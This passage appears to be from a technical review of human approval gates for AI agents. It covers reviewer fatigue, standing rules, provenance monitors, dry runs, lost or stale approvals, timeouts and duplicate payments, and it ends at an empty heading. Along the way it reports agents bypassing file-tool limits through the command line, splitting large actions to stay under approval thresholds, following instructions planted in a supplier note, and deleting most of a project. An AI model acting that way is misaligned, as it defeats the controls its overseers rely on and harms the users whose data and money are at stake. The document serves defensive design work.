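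Both surveys rely on what people said about themselves, and neither sample represents developers in general. Usage records from Anthropic's Claude Code don't depend on self-reports. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that its users approve 93% of permission prompts. One can't tell much about how carefully they review from that rate without knowing how many of the requests were wrong. A perfect reviewer of the retailer's website prices, for example, would approve 98%. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to be replacing gates with monitoring. That works for file edits, but a payment may have gone through before anyone interrupts it.

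Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of file misuse. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. A gate with too many prompts may therefore end up with no reviewer, because its users can turn it off. In 31 of the reports, a person did get a request but couldn't tell from it what the command would do. These counts don't show how much automatic approval raises the risk, because nobody knows how many harmless sessions ran the same way.

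*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Nobody has established how many approvals a day people in general can handle with care, so a company has to measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch at different volumes. One way to do this is to add a few requests with known errors and then block them whatever the reviewer decides.

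### Thresholds and standing rules

A company can reduce the number of requests with a threshold gate, which requires approval only for actions above a limit, such as large payments. It can also set a standing rule in advance for a whole class of actions, usually "allow", "ask" or "never".

Under the review rule, if the agent is right 98% of the time and a review costs €2, a reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes should see every action that could cost more than €111. If the reviewer catches only 60%, the limit rises to €167. The retailer would have to translate these losses into something its software can measure. The percentage change in price is a poor substitute, because a 10% mistake on a product that sells 5,000 times a month costs far more than a 50% mistake on one that sells twice.

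Standing rules work only if people are willing to decide in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. In a second group, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. A third group first wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

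The group that approved every action took about eight seconds per decision and blocked 60% of the unnecessary actions. The rule writers received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but blocked only 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When those rules required them to decide on unnecessary actions, they approved 67%, compared with 40% in the first group. Only 15 of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead in the third group ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

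Having fewer requests did not make people more careful, which is a problem for threshold gates because they rest partly on the hope that it will. The evidence is limited, though, because all the decisions together took about two minutes, too short for fatigue to build up, and no real money was at stake. The rule writers also saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", and Yan can't explain why they approved so many. A safer conclusion is that "ask" only postpones a decision. Every private-information request in the simulation was unnecessary, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the tasks, but 23 of the 35 rule writers chose "ask".

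Rules also fail when the software misjudges the risk of an action. Yan built a language-model classifier that assigns tools to categories based on their names, descriptions and input fields. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category. Sending its uncertain cases to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the classifier was confident about most of its mistakes. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the rate may be lower in ordinary use. But like the action labels discussed earlier, such a classifier would miss the effects that other systems produce in response to an action.

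Standing rules also tend to loosen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that current products have no systematic way to narrow it again. An expiry date on each permission would at least make someone reconsider it.

### Large actions in small pieces

A limit on single actions doesn't restrict their total. Suppose a person has to approve any price cut of more than 20%. The fall from €145 to €17 would need approval, but ten successive cuts of just over 19% would reach the same price without it. Similarly, ten deposits of €400 would pass under a €500 limit.

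An agent may split a large order without any bad intention, because splitting is an obvious way to finish the task if the software rejects the order. Agents already get around other kinds of limits. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a rule covered the agent's built-in file tools but not the command line, through which the agent could do the same thing. Ordinary processes split actions too, for example when purchasing creates a separate order for each line of a supplier's notice.

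The retailer can reduce the problem by comparing each new price with the last one a person approved, and by adding up all deposits to the same supplier over a week. The total has to cover every agent and credential that can pay that supplier, or deposits split among them can still avoid approval.

Many small errors with a common cause are harder to detect. If the agent misreads an exchange rate and sets 2,000 prices 5% too low, each change is below the limit and looks reasonable on its own. The retailer would need to limit the combined effect of a run and show the reviewer the whole run as one request.

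### Whether human approval can scale

Some security specialists conclude that companies should rely much less on approvals. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), part of its coverage of the Black Hat security conference, reports that companies are expected to deploy agents by the thousands and that human approval, though common, isn't always the recommended safeguard. Simple arithmetic supports the specialists' view, since a thousand agents that each make five requests a day, at two minutes per request, would occupy 21 full-time reviewers even if they did nothing else.

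The alternative is bounded permissions, which are software-enforced limits on what an agent can do. The retailer's agent might have a payment credential that works only for listed suppliers and up to a fixed weekly total. Such a limit is as strict for the ten-thousandth payment as for the first. Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument for files. Their file system stages changes and also enforces rules on sensitive locations, so the user has to decide only about sensitive access and the final result.

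But fixed limits can fail too. Zhong and colleagues found that rigid policies contributed to 130 of the 290 reports. Some policies were too loose to prevent the damage, and others blocked legitimate work until users switched them off. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that people remain indispensable because nobody can list every permission a task will need, and because some decisions depend on preferences the user never wrote down. A second language model acting as judge also lacks this information, and an attacker may be able to manipulate it too. The paper surveys 21 agent systems that companies and open-source communities built for real use. All of them involve people in security decisions, and 15 ask for approval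 while the agent is running. This shows that their developers consider human involvement necessary, but not that the approvals work, and the paper describes their current form as broken.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that today's approvals work badly but blame the design of the systems. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who mostly watch an automated system lose the skills and situational awareness they need when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. Because testing can't cover everything a flexible agent might do, Mitchell and colleagues still want people to judge its actions as it works. They ask developers to add deliberate friction at important points and to help reviewers regain an overview of what the agent is doing. They also ask companies to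 rotate reviewers, train them to recognize fatigue, and give them enough practice to keep their skills.

Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from other kinds of automation or from people using AI for their own work. The proposals are plausible but have drawbacks. Friction lengthens each review and therefore the queue. Rotating reviewers may prevent habits from forming, but it also brings in people who know the products and suppliers less well. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotation, along with a second look at long unbroken runs of approvals and a display that shows reviewers their approval rate next to the defects found later. That display would provide the information missing from their study.

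The two sides agree that a stream of routine prompts protects very little, but they differ on how many serious errors a company can describe in advance. Some are easy to describe precisely. A rule against selling below cost, for example, would always stop the €17 cartridge pack without a reviewer. But if the agent matched the supplier's line to a similar product at a similar price, no simple rule would catch the error, and only a person who compared the two descriptions would have a good chance of noticing it. Bounded permissions should therefore handle whatever a company can state as a rule, which leaves reviewers more time for cases that need judgement. How well they use that time depends largely on the information in the request.

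Lonkar sets two conditions for choosing a threshold: the errors that get through must stay below a fixed maximum, and the reviews must fit into the reviewers' available hours. If no threshold meets both, the process isn't ready to run automatically, and Lonkar warns against raising the maximum after seeing the test results. The company can then hire reviewers, improve the agent or take the action away from it. If it sends the extra requests to the same reviewers anyway, they will probably catch a smaller share of errors than it counted on.

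## What a reviewer must see to judge a step by what it completes

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a harmful action if the request shows only the action itself. Some actions are harmful because of what the agent did earlier, and others because of what other systems will do next. The request therefore has to show both, which is possible only if that information exists when the chain reaches the approval gate.

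### A permitted file for a permitted recipient

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. But sending the file would give the auditor the raw data that the user had excluded.

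Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a person can recognize it only by connecting the action with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a message to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the action itself. The retailer's cartridge error is largely cumulative, because the price of €17 looks wrong only to someone who knows about the faulty match at a2.

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 pairs of office workflows. Both workflows in a pair end with the same action, but it breaks a policy in only one of them. In one pair, an agent publishes a spring-sale update, with the required approval in one workflow and without it in the other. A language model that saw only the final action detected 9% of the violations. When it also reconstructed the relevant facts from the earlier steps, such as approvals, recipients and file contents, it detected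 96%.

The 9% isn't typical of ordinary work, because Cong and colleagues deliberately chose final actions that look harmless. Access to the history wasn't enough, since a filter that read the earlier steps without reconstructing those facts still left 92% of the violations in place. Outside the benchmark, Cong and colleagues audited an online retailer's marketing assistant and found that a routine request to synchronize a campaign would have sent internal pricing information to an outside platform.

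### Recording where a file came from

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that supplies this history without relying on the agent's own account. For each tool call, it records the operation, the actual values, the files and recipients involved, and the observed effects. From these records it builds a lineage graph, which shows what each file came from, where copies went and who gained access.

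If the agent creates a file z′ after reading the inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits all their recorded sources:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

This rule is deliberately cautious, so a new file inherits a confidential document as a possible source even if the agent read the document without using it. In the invoice case, the monitor also has to consider how the agent produced the file, because a legitimate file of totals comes from the raw rows too.

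Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor computes the combined effect of the action and its history and compares it with the user's restriction. It returns "unknown" if the relevant record is incomplete, so that missing evidence doesn't count as permission. If the record is complete, it returns "violation" when the effect conflicts with the restriction and "allowed" when it doesn't.

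### A screen organized around the consequence

The approval screen uses the same records and follows four principles:

- Quote the user's original restriction word for word.
- Show the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from the monitor's records.
- State the combined effect of the pending action and the relevant history in one place.
- Link each claim to the recorded events that support it, and show any gaps in the record.

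In the invoice case, the screen shows that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The screen doesn't flag this as a violation, so the reviewer has to compare these facts with the quoted restriction, "summary totals only".

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's restriction. This gave 960 decisions.

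| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact values of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact values, user's restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

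Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of organizing it is less certain. After adjustment for differences such as the task and workflow length, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the composed statement than with the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so there may be no benefit. Reviewers were about five seconds faster with the composed statement than with the log, but took twice as long as with an ordinary prompt.

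The extra time could still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, reviewing the retailer's website prices saved money only if reviewers caught more than two thirds of the errors. Participants stopped 45% of unsafe requests with the ordinary prompt, 67.5% with the log and 75.8% with the composed statement. If these rates carried over, the reviews would save money with the log or the composed statement, but not with the ordinary prompt. The rates would probably be lower in practice, because reviewers who rarely see a bad request can get into the habit of approving.

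The composed statement didn't help when a violation depended on a connection across several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may compress too much, and that reviewers may need a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation.

A clearer screen can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent shows its user. In a study with 12 people, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In an earlier study by the same researchers, one participant believed a log that reported three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two. Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence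 matched accuracy slightly better with their screen than with the log. But they used correct statements and haven't tested whether reviewers would notice a false one.

A reviewer may approve a step even when the screen shows a correct and alarming number. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The Bank of England's *final notice from boe and pra to citigroup global markets limited* explains that the system produced 711 alerts in one pop-up, with only the first 18 lines visible, and that the trader could override many of them without reading them all. Global Relay's *Citi incurs £61.6m in fines for lack of effective trading controls* reports that after the system blocked part of the order, a last pop-up showed the remaining $196 billion, and the trader pressed OK. Showing the intended $58 million next to that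 figure would have revealed that the order was more than 3,000 times too large. An approval screen should show what someone asked for beside what is about to happen.

### How often the monitor is right

A violation that the monitor misses won't appear in its statement, so Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately. Of 120 scripted violations, it identified 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It found 95% of the local violations and 86% of the cumulative ones. On 120 harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

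They also used the monitor as an automatic gate that blocked every "violation" and "unknown". With the gate, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52, and the other in 7, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Both agents used small language models, so the number of harmful attempts is weak evidence about current agents. The detection results are more informative because they depend mainly on the monitor's records.

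Those records have to be nearly complete. When the monitor received only part of them, it found 64% of the cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" reduced the share of legitimate runs completed to 77%. An event-driven company may well have only partial records, because other teams' systems may not report their actions.

### Showing effects that have not happened yet

The monitor traces a file back through completed steps. A reviewer at a4, the catalogue write, also needs evidence about later steps. For the cartridge error, a useful screen would show: "The new price comes from a supplier's line for one cartridge, but the product is a pack of ten. Saving it will email the offer to ten thousand customers, order 300 packs and pay the supplier a deposit." Only some of this information is easy to get before the write.

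| What the screen has to show | Can the software supply it before a4? |
|---|---|
| The supplier's line beside the matched product | Yes, from the agent's records |
| The old price, the new price and the cost | Yes, from the catalogue and the supplier's notice |
| The systems that will react | Partly, from the list of subscribers |
| The email and the number of recipients | Only if the mailing system can prepare a mailing without sending it |
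| The size of the order | Only if purchasing can calculate an order without placing it |
| The amount of the deposit | Only if the payment system can calculate it for a proposed order |
| How many customers will buy at the new price | No, it can only estimate this |

The list of subscribers would leave out the Friday newsletter, for example.

A dry run, in which software processes a request without making the change, could supply some of the missing figures. *KEP-576* (2018), a design document for Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers, describes one. The server checks the request, applies any automatic modifications and returns the result without saving it. Some values in the result are left empty, such as an identifier that would exist only after a real save.

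Kubernetes lets other programs help check a request, and some of them make changes elsewhere in the process. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, each of these programs must declare that it won't make such changes during a dry run. If one hasn't, Kubernetes doesn't contact it and the whole dry run fails.

A dry run still doesn't show the later reactions. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* notes that the server doesn't store the object, so programs that react to stored changes aren't triggered. A similar trial in the retailer's catalogue would show that the catalogue accepts €17, but it would publish no event and so wouldn't show what emails or orders would follow.

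To show those effects in advance, the retailer would have to request a preview from each subscriber. The mailing system could return a draft and a count of recipients. Purchasing could return a proposed order, and the payment system would need that order to calculate the deposit. Kubernetes' rule is a good model because a subscriber that ignored the "trial" marker would send real emails. If a subscriber doesn't support previews, the screen should list its effects as unknown.

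Declarations are a substitute that takes less work. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) has each tool declare whether it reads, writes or destroys something and which resources it touches, with a wildcard for any value not yet known. Purchasing could declare this way that a price change may lead to an order with any supplier. The reviewer would then know that an order was possible, but not whether it would be for three packs or 300.

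Observed effects can differ greatly from expected ones. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Caper, a system that runs a coding agent's command in an isolated copy of the project and reports what changed. An approver then decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. The tests used 102 tasks in which a command secretly damaged a file, each paired with a harmless task that used the same command.

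| Evidence given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the approver saw predicted effects, it prevented at least as much harm as when it saw observed effects, but it also blocked most of the harmless tasks. The approver was a language model, so the test doesn't show how people would respond. A weaker model also blocked far fewer harmless tasks when it saw observed effects, but it didn't prevent more harm, so the reviewer must be capable even when the evidence is good.

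Like the staged file system described earlier, Caper can't undo a message once it has been sent, so it disables outside network access. A preview from the mailing or payment system likewise has to stop before any mail is sent or payment is made.

When nobody can predict the exact effects of a step, a reviewer can still approve limits on them. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. Its approval screen shows the permitted samples, the objective, the method and the maximum number of injections. After approval, the software checks each submission against these limits without asking the reviewer again. The retailer's reviewer could similarly approve a price change with an order of at most 50 packs, provided purchasing enforced the limit.

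### Placing the gate where the evidence exists

A gate is badly placed if the reviewer has to make a decision before the evidence for it exists. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that requires a manager's review when a customer's past losses exceed $250,000. A check finds losses of $210,000 and lets the application continue. A later document adds $75,000, but the insurer doesn't repeat the check and issues a quote without the review. The check has to run on the final total, before the insurer commits itself.

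Moving a gate later can create the opposite problem, because evidence may be lost along the way. In another of their examples, an insurance application contains five facts that together call for further review. Each step summarizes the previous step's file, and only one of the five facts reaches the underwriter, who reasonably approves the application. Kurady and colleagues recommend going back to the original application instead of relying on the summaries. Both examples are invented, so they show how such failures can happen but not how often they do.

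The retailer could lose evidence in the same way. The "price changed" event may contain only a product number and a price, so the reviewer at S2 wouldn't see the supplier's line. If the event included a link to the agent's records, the S2 screen could show the line beside the offer.

A gate on a4 is therefore a good place to catch the cartridge error, but a poor place to approve the mailing or the order unless the mailing and purchasing systems can preview them. Without previews, those systems should draft the mailing and the order, and a person should approve each draft before it goes out.

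## Making the approval govern what is executed

An approval decision can have no effect on what happens next, even when the gate is well placed and the reviewer is careful. Software has to pass the decision from the approval screen to the step that sends the payment or email, and sometimes the decision is lost or arrives after the facts have changed.

### Two duties

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two duties. Refusal safety means that an action the reviewer rejects must not happen, and a rejected effect counts as a violation even if something reverses it later. Authorization completeness means that an approved action must finish within a set number of turns, provided it is still possible and any conditions attached to the approval still hold.

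Tests need to check both that approved actions are completed and that rejected ones are prevented. On 100 test cases, a program that never acted prevented every rejected effect but completed none of the approved actions, while a program that always acted completed every approved action but also carried out every rejected one.

Even when an approval gate covers an action, the next step may ignore the reviewer's answer, or the run may never resume. Deng and colleagues therefore audited the model that chooses the next tool call, the framework that pauses and resumes the agent, and the workflow that connects the decision to its effect. In each case they checked the resulting data or the requests sent to outside services rather than relying on the agent's own report.

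### Models that leave approved work unfinished

The model test used 100 cases from a simulated online shop, such as cancelling an order or changing an address. Three models each handled every case twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. They completed 293 of the 300 approved tasks and carried out none of the 300 rejected actions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100 approved tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97 and GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96.

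In one unfinished case, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled one order and then asked again about another that the user had already approved. Other cases were more defensible. In one, the model found a price difference and asked the user to confirm it, which is sensible if the user didn't know about it when approving.

In a larger set of 3,300 runs, all with approvals, the models left 68 unfinished. They finished all 450 runs in which the prompt included a running list of what the user had approved and what was already done. Such a list is easy to add, but the improvement could be due to chance because only a few tasks failed. Deng and colleagues also chose cases likely to cause trouble, so these rates don't measure how often models drop approved work in ordinary use.

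### Frameworks that lose an approval

CrewAI, a framework for building agents, lost far more approvals. A CrewAI flow can run several branches in parallel and wait for all of them before continuing. If the flow paused for approval where branches met, or at a step that chose between branches, version 1.15.37 recorded the approval but didn't reschedule the approved step. It failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions, although it still had the decision and all the data it needed. It carried out none of the 672 rejected actions.

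Deng and colleagues repaired a copy of CrewAI's code so that a resumed flow kept track of the branches it was still waiting for and handled them. The repaired copy completed all 672 approved actions. The tests reused 42 proposed actions under different conditions, so the 50% failure rate depends on how many of those conditions involved the fault. A company whose flows never pause at such a point might never encounter the fault, but a company that does may not notice, because the approval is on record. If the retailer's deposit got stuck this way, the retailer might first find out when the supplier cancelled the order.

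Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lost approvals in a different situation, when two arrived in a single reply. An agent proposed two cancellations at once and the user approved both, but ADK carried out only one, in all three tasks and with all three models. When the approvals arrived separately, it carried out both, so an application can avoid the fault by sending each approval separately until it is fixed. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* describes the confirmation feature as experimental and requires the identifier in each answer to match the one in its request. LangChain likewise tells developers to match answers to requests by identifier when several branches pause together. Deng and colleagues found no lost approvals in smaller tests of LangChain's and OpenAI's frameworks.

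### Workflows that ignore a rejection

For the workflow test, Deng and colleagues selected 100 public n8n workflows that appeared to contain an approval. They replaced the outside services with stand-ins that recorded requests, then ran each workflow with both Approve and Reject. In 59 workflows, they could compare the same action after each answer. Four of these carried out the action after Reject, although each contained a gate.

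Three of the four never checked the reviewer's answer. They sent a customer a reply, queued a video for production or published a social media post whether the reviewer clicked approve or reject. The fourth had a separate branch for rejections, but that branch set the status to "Approved". Changing the status to "Pending" fixed it. The other three need a condition after the approval step that lets the action proceed only if the answer is "approved", so that a rejection, an empty reply or an unknown value blocks it.

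Four of 59 is 6.8%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 16.2%. The researchers picked workflows whose approval paths they could interpret and had to exclude 41 of the 100, so the figure isn't an estimate for companies' private workflows. But it weakens Tang and colleagues' already low count of n8n templates with a human approval step, because they counted the step whether or not the approver's answer made any difference.

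### Approvals that go stale

An approval becomes stale when the content or circumstances the reviewer judged have changed. Deng and colleagues showed this with Agno, another agent framework, in a simulated bank. A user approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. While the run was paused, another authorized payment used up the reserve. Agno then resumed and made the transfer anyway in all four approved runs with each of the three models.

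In a second test, the user withdrew a transfer and approved a different one. Agno carried out the old transfer before it processed the new message, again in four runs per model. The old approval belonged to a pending tool call, which the new message didn't cancel. An application that lets people change their minds therefore has to cancel the pending call itself. The set-up differed somewhat between models, so these runs show that the faults are reproducible but not how common they are.

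Even if a request's content is frozen, the facts it relies on can change before it is executed. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the tool's name and parameters when it asks for approval and restores them afterwards, so nothing in the call can change during the wait. But suppose a reviewer at the retailer approves an email that offers a product for €130, and a colleague raises the catalogue price to €145 before the email goes out. The email would still match what the reviewer approved, but its price would be wrong.

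The software therefore has to check the facts again after the wait. LangChain advises developers to re-read prices, stock and policy before making a change. *Right to History* (2026) describes a design that repeats all the permission checks on an approved action, because permissions may have changed during the wait. Even then, another payment could use up the reserve between the check and the transfer. If the bank's interface allows it, the request should include the condition ("transfer only if €5,000 remains"), so the bank checks the balance and moves the money in one operation.

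### How long an approval stays valid

An expiry time is the simplest protection against stale approvals, but an approval's age is a poor guide to whether it is still correct. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) replayed decisions in five simulated self-adjusting computer systems, such as a sensor network and a job scheduler. Of the approvals that were correct when given, between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer correct eight simulation steps later. In one system, the share of verdicts that changed rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In two others, it was about 48% after one step and hardly rose after that.

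Their alternative estimates an approval's lifetime from how close the situation is to the limit and how fast it has been moving:

lifetime = distance from the limit / recent change per step

For example, if the retailer's account is €2,000 above its required reserve and the balance has recently moved by about €500 an hour, approval of a payment that fits within the margin would last about four hours, less one hour for every €500 of the payment. In the sensor network, this rule reduced expired approvals from 24% to zero without lowering performance. A fixed deadline lowered performance considerably because it also discarded approvals that were still valid.

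An automatic checker made all these approvals, and a simulation step has no fixed length, so the percentages can't be applied to human approvals at a company. The formula can also fail when something changes suddenly, such as when a large bill arrives. It is most useful when the software can't check the condition again just before acting.

Requiring a new approval whenever any time has passed would mean asking people too often. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many requests tire people and lead them to grant broad, lasting permissions. The retailer should save the facts the decision depended on, such as the price and the account balance, and ask again only if one of them has changed enough to matter.

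### Tying the approval to content, policy and path

*Guarded Commits* turns the approval into a record that a program must check before it releases the action. The record contains a hash of the approved content. A hash is a short code calculated from a file or message, and in practice any change to the content produces a different code. The software also saves the evidence that the reviewer saw. Besides an approval on the path that the run took, the program requires the following:

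- The content about to go out has the same hash as the approved content. If the reviewer edited it, the record holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result may go out.
- The decision was made under the version of the company's approval policy that the software fixed at the start of the run, and with the same set of earlier decisions available.
- If the decision came from an earlier approval or an automatic rule, it passes additional tests.

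If any of these checks fails, the program blocks the action. Suppose a reviewer at S2 approves an email to 400 customers, and the mailing system then rebuilds the list with 10,000. The program blocks the email only if the approved content included the list, because then the hash no longer matches. If the reviewer approved only the text, the email goes to all 10,000. Because the policy version is fixed when a run starts, a company that tightens its policy should cancel any waiting runs that the new rules affect.

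A matching hash doesn't rule out changes elsewhere, such as the new catalogue price in the €130 example. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also ties an approval to a version of the surrounding data. In its example, someone approves marking an invoice as paid, and the company then blocks the vendor. The block creates a new version of the data, which invalidates the approval. A company has to include enough data to catch important changes, but not so much that unrelated changes keep sending requests back to the reviewer.

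### Reusing an earlier decision

Reviewers sometimes see the same request twice, and reusing the first answer would save them time. *Guarded Commits* permits this only if three things hold:

1. The approval policy is still the same version.
2. The new case matches the old one exactly, after the software has removed differences that don't matter, such as the order of files in a code change.
3. The original reviewer's authority is sufficient for the new case and passes a check that it is still current.

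Each reuse of an approval creates a new record that points to the original decision. That record can't be the source for another reuse, so every approval traces directly to a person or to a rule that the policy permits.

The paper applied the matching test to 271,035 records of past decisions. The last column below shows how often the person's own decision had differed from the reused answer.

| Type of decision | Records | Reviews avoided | Different decision among those avoided |
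|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | about 4% |
| Machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | about 32% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | about 38% |

The matching test for writing suggestions compared the preceding text and the prompt but not the suggestion itself, which may explain much of the disagreement. Reusing an earlier decision is safe only if the comparison includes everything the decision depends on. For the retailer's prices, that means at least the supplier's line, the matched product, the cost, and the old and new prices. Few cases would then match, so reuse would save little time.

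An automatic rule did worse. It approved short, low-risk translations without review if they passed checks on terminology, length and structure. People had decided differently in about 63% of the additional cases it let through. A keyword search could classify only 14% of all the disagreements over translations. In some of those, people had smoothed awkward wording, which the rule didn't check. The reviewers' decisions weren't necessarily better, but a rule whose results differ from theirs this often can't replace them.

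These results show that the design is feasible. The software could reconstruct the records, and all 252,386 saved pieces of content produced the expected hash. But the data contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the third condition was tested only artificially. Nobody has yet compared the design with an ordinary approval system to see whether it prevents more wrong actions.

### When nobody answers

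Some products continue when a reviewer doesn't answer. According to n8n's *Wait* documentation, a developer can set a time limit on waiting for an outside reply, after which the workflow resumes automatically. The action then goes ahead unless the next step checks whether an answer arrived. CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows* lets the developer set a default outcome for when a reviewer presses Enter without typing anything. One of its code samples uses "approved", while others use "rejected" or "needs_revision", which the page calls the safe default.

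If silence counts as approval, the gate works only when someone is available. Let k be the reviewer's catch rate and s the share of requests that nobody answers in time. If errors are equally common in both groups, the gate stops

k(1 − s)

of all errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors but misses the deadline for a quarter of the requests stops only 60%. The share is likely to fall further on busy days, when more requests go unanswered. At night or during holidays, s may be close to 1, and then there is effectively no gate.

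A timeout should count as a rejection, as it does in *Right to History*. Elastic, which makes search and security software, takes a similar approach. According to its *Human-in-the-loop workflows*, an approval step in newer versions fails by default if nobody responds within 24 hours.

However, blocking the action may leave things in an unsafe state. If nobody answers the request for the deposit at S4, the supplier order from S3 is still open. The timeout has to trigger the same clean-up as a rejection, well before the two-hour cancellation window closes. For an order placed at 10:02, the software could send a reminder at 10:45, pass the request to a second reviewer at 11:15, and cancel the order at 11:45 if there is still no answer. Temporal's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* describes timers for this purpose that still go off if the servers restart during the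 wait.

The software also has to close the approval request when its time runs out. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, lists a fault in which the request stays on screen after someone stops a run, and a late click on "Allow" still runs the step. With the same fault after a timeout, a late click would pay a deposit on a cancelled order.

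### When a resumed run acts twice

A run that resumes after approval can repeat work it has already done. In LangChain's framework, for example, a step that creates a supplier order and then pauses for approval creates a second order when it restarts. LangChain tells developers to put such actions after the pause, preferably in a separate step. Cloudflare's tool for running model-written code also restarts the code, but it takes the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating them.

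Neither method helps when the software doesn't know whether a call succeeded. Suppose the payment system receives the request for a deposit, but its confirmation never arrives. The obvious response is to check whether the deposit exists and send the request again only if it doesn't. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that this can't always work. Compare two situations:

1. The request got lost and will never run.
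2. The request is still on its way and will run in ten minutes.

If the software checks after one minute, it finds no deposit in either situation. It has to send the request again to complete the payment in the first situation, but doing so in the second produces two deposits. Waiting longer before checking helps only if there is a known limit on how long a request can take.

Li then tested nine recent models on simulated services, in 25,930 runs. When a request had succeeded but the reply was lost, the strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, they created a duplicate in 56% of runs.

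The solution to duplicate requests is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognize and ignore a repeat. When Li let every service accept keys, the duplicate rate across the tested models fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the second. The surrounding software, rather than the agent, should therefore attach the key.

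Deriving the key from the approval record, as in *Guarded Commits*, gives each approval its own key, which stays the same however late the retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead derives the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval. With that method, a retry in the next interval would have a different key and could cause a second payment. Two genuine orders with identical content in the same interval would share a key, so the service would ignore one of them.

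Some services, including many mail systems, don't accept keys. *HGC* (2026), a design for controlling agents from different providers, issues a single-use permission for each approved action and marks it as used immediately before sending. This prevents duplicates, but if the computer fails after marking the permission and before sending, the approved email may never go out. Joshi recommends logging an action before it starts, so that after a crash the software can mark its outcome as unknown and tell the agent to check before repeating it. For an email to ten thousand customers, it would be safer to have a person check with the mail provider.

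### Approve and reject the same case

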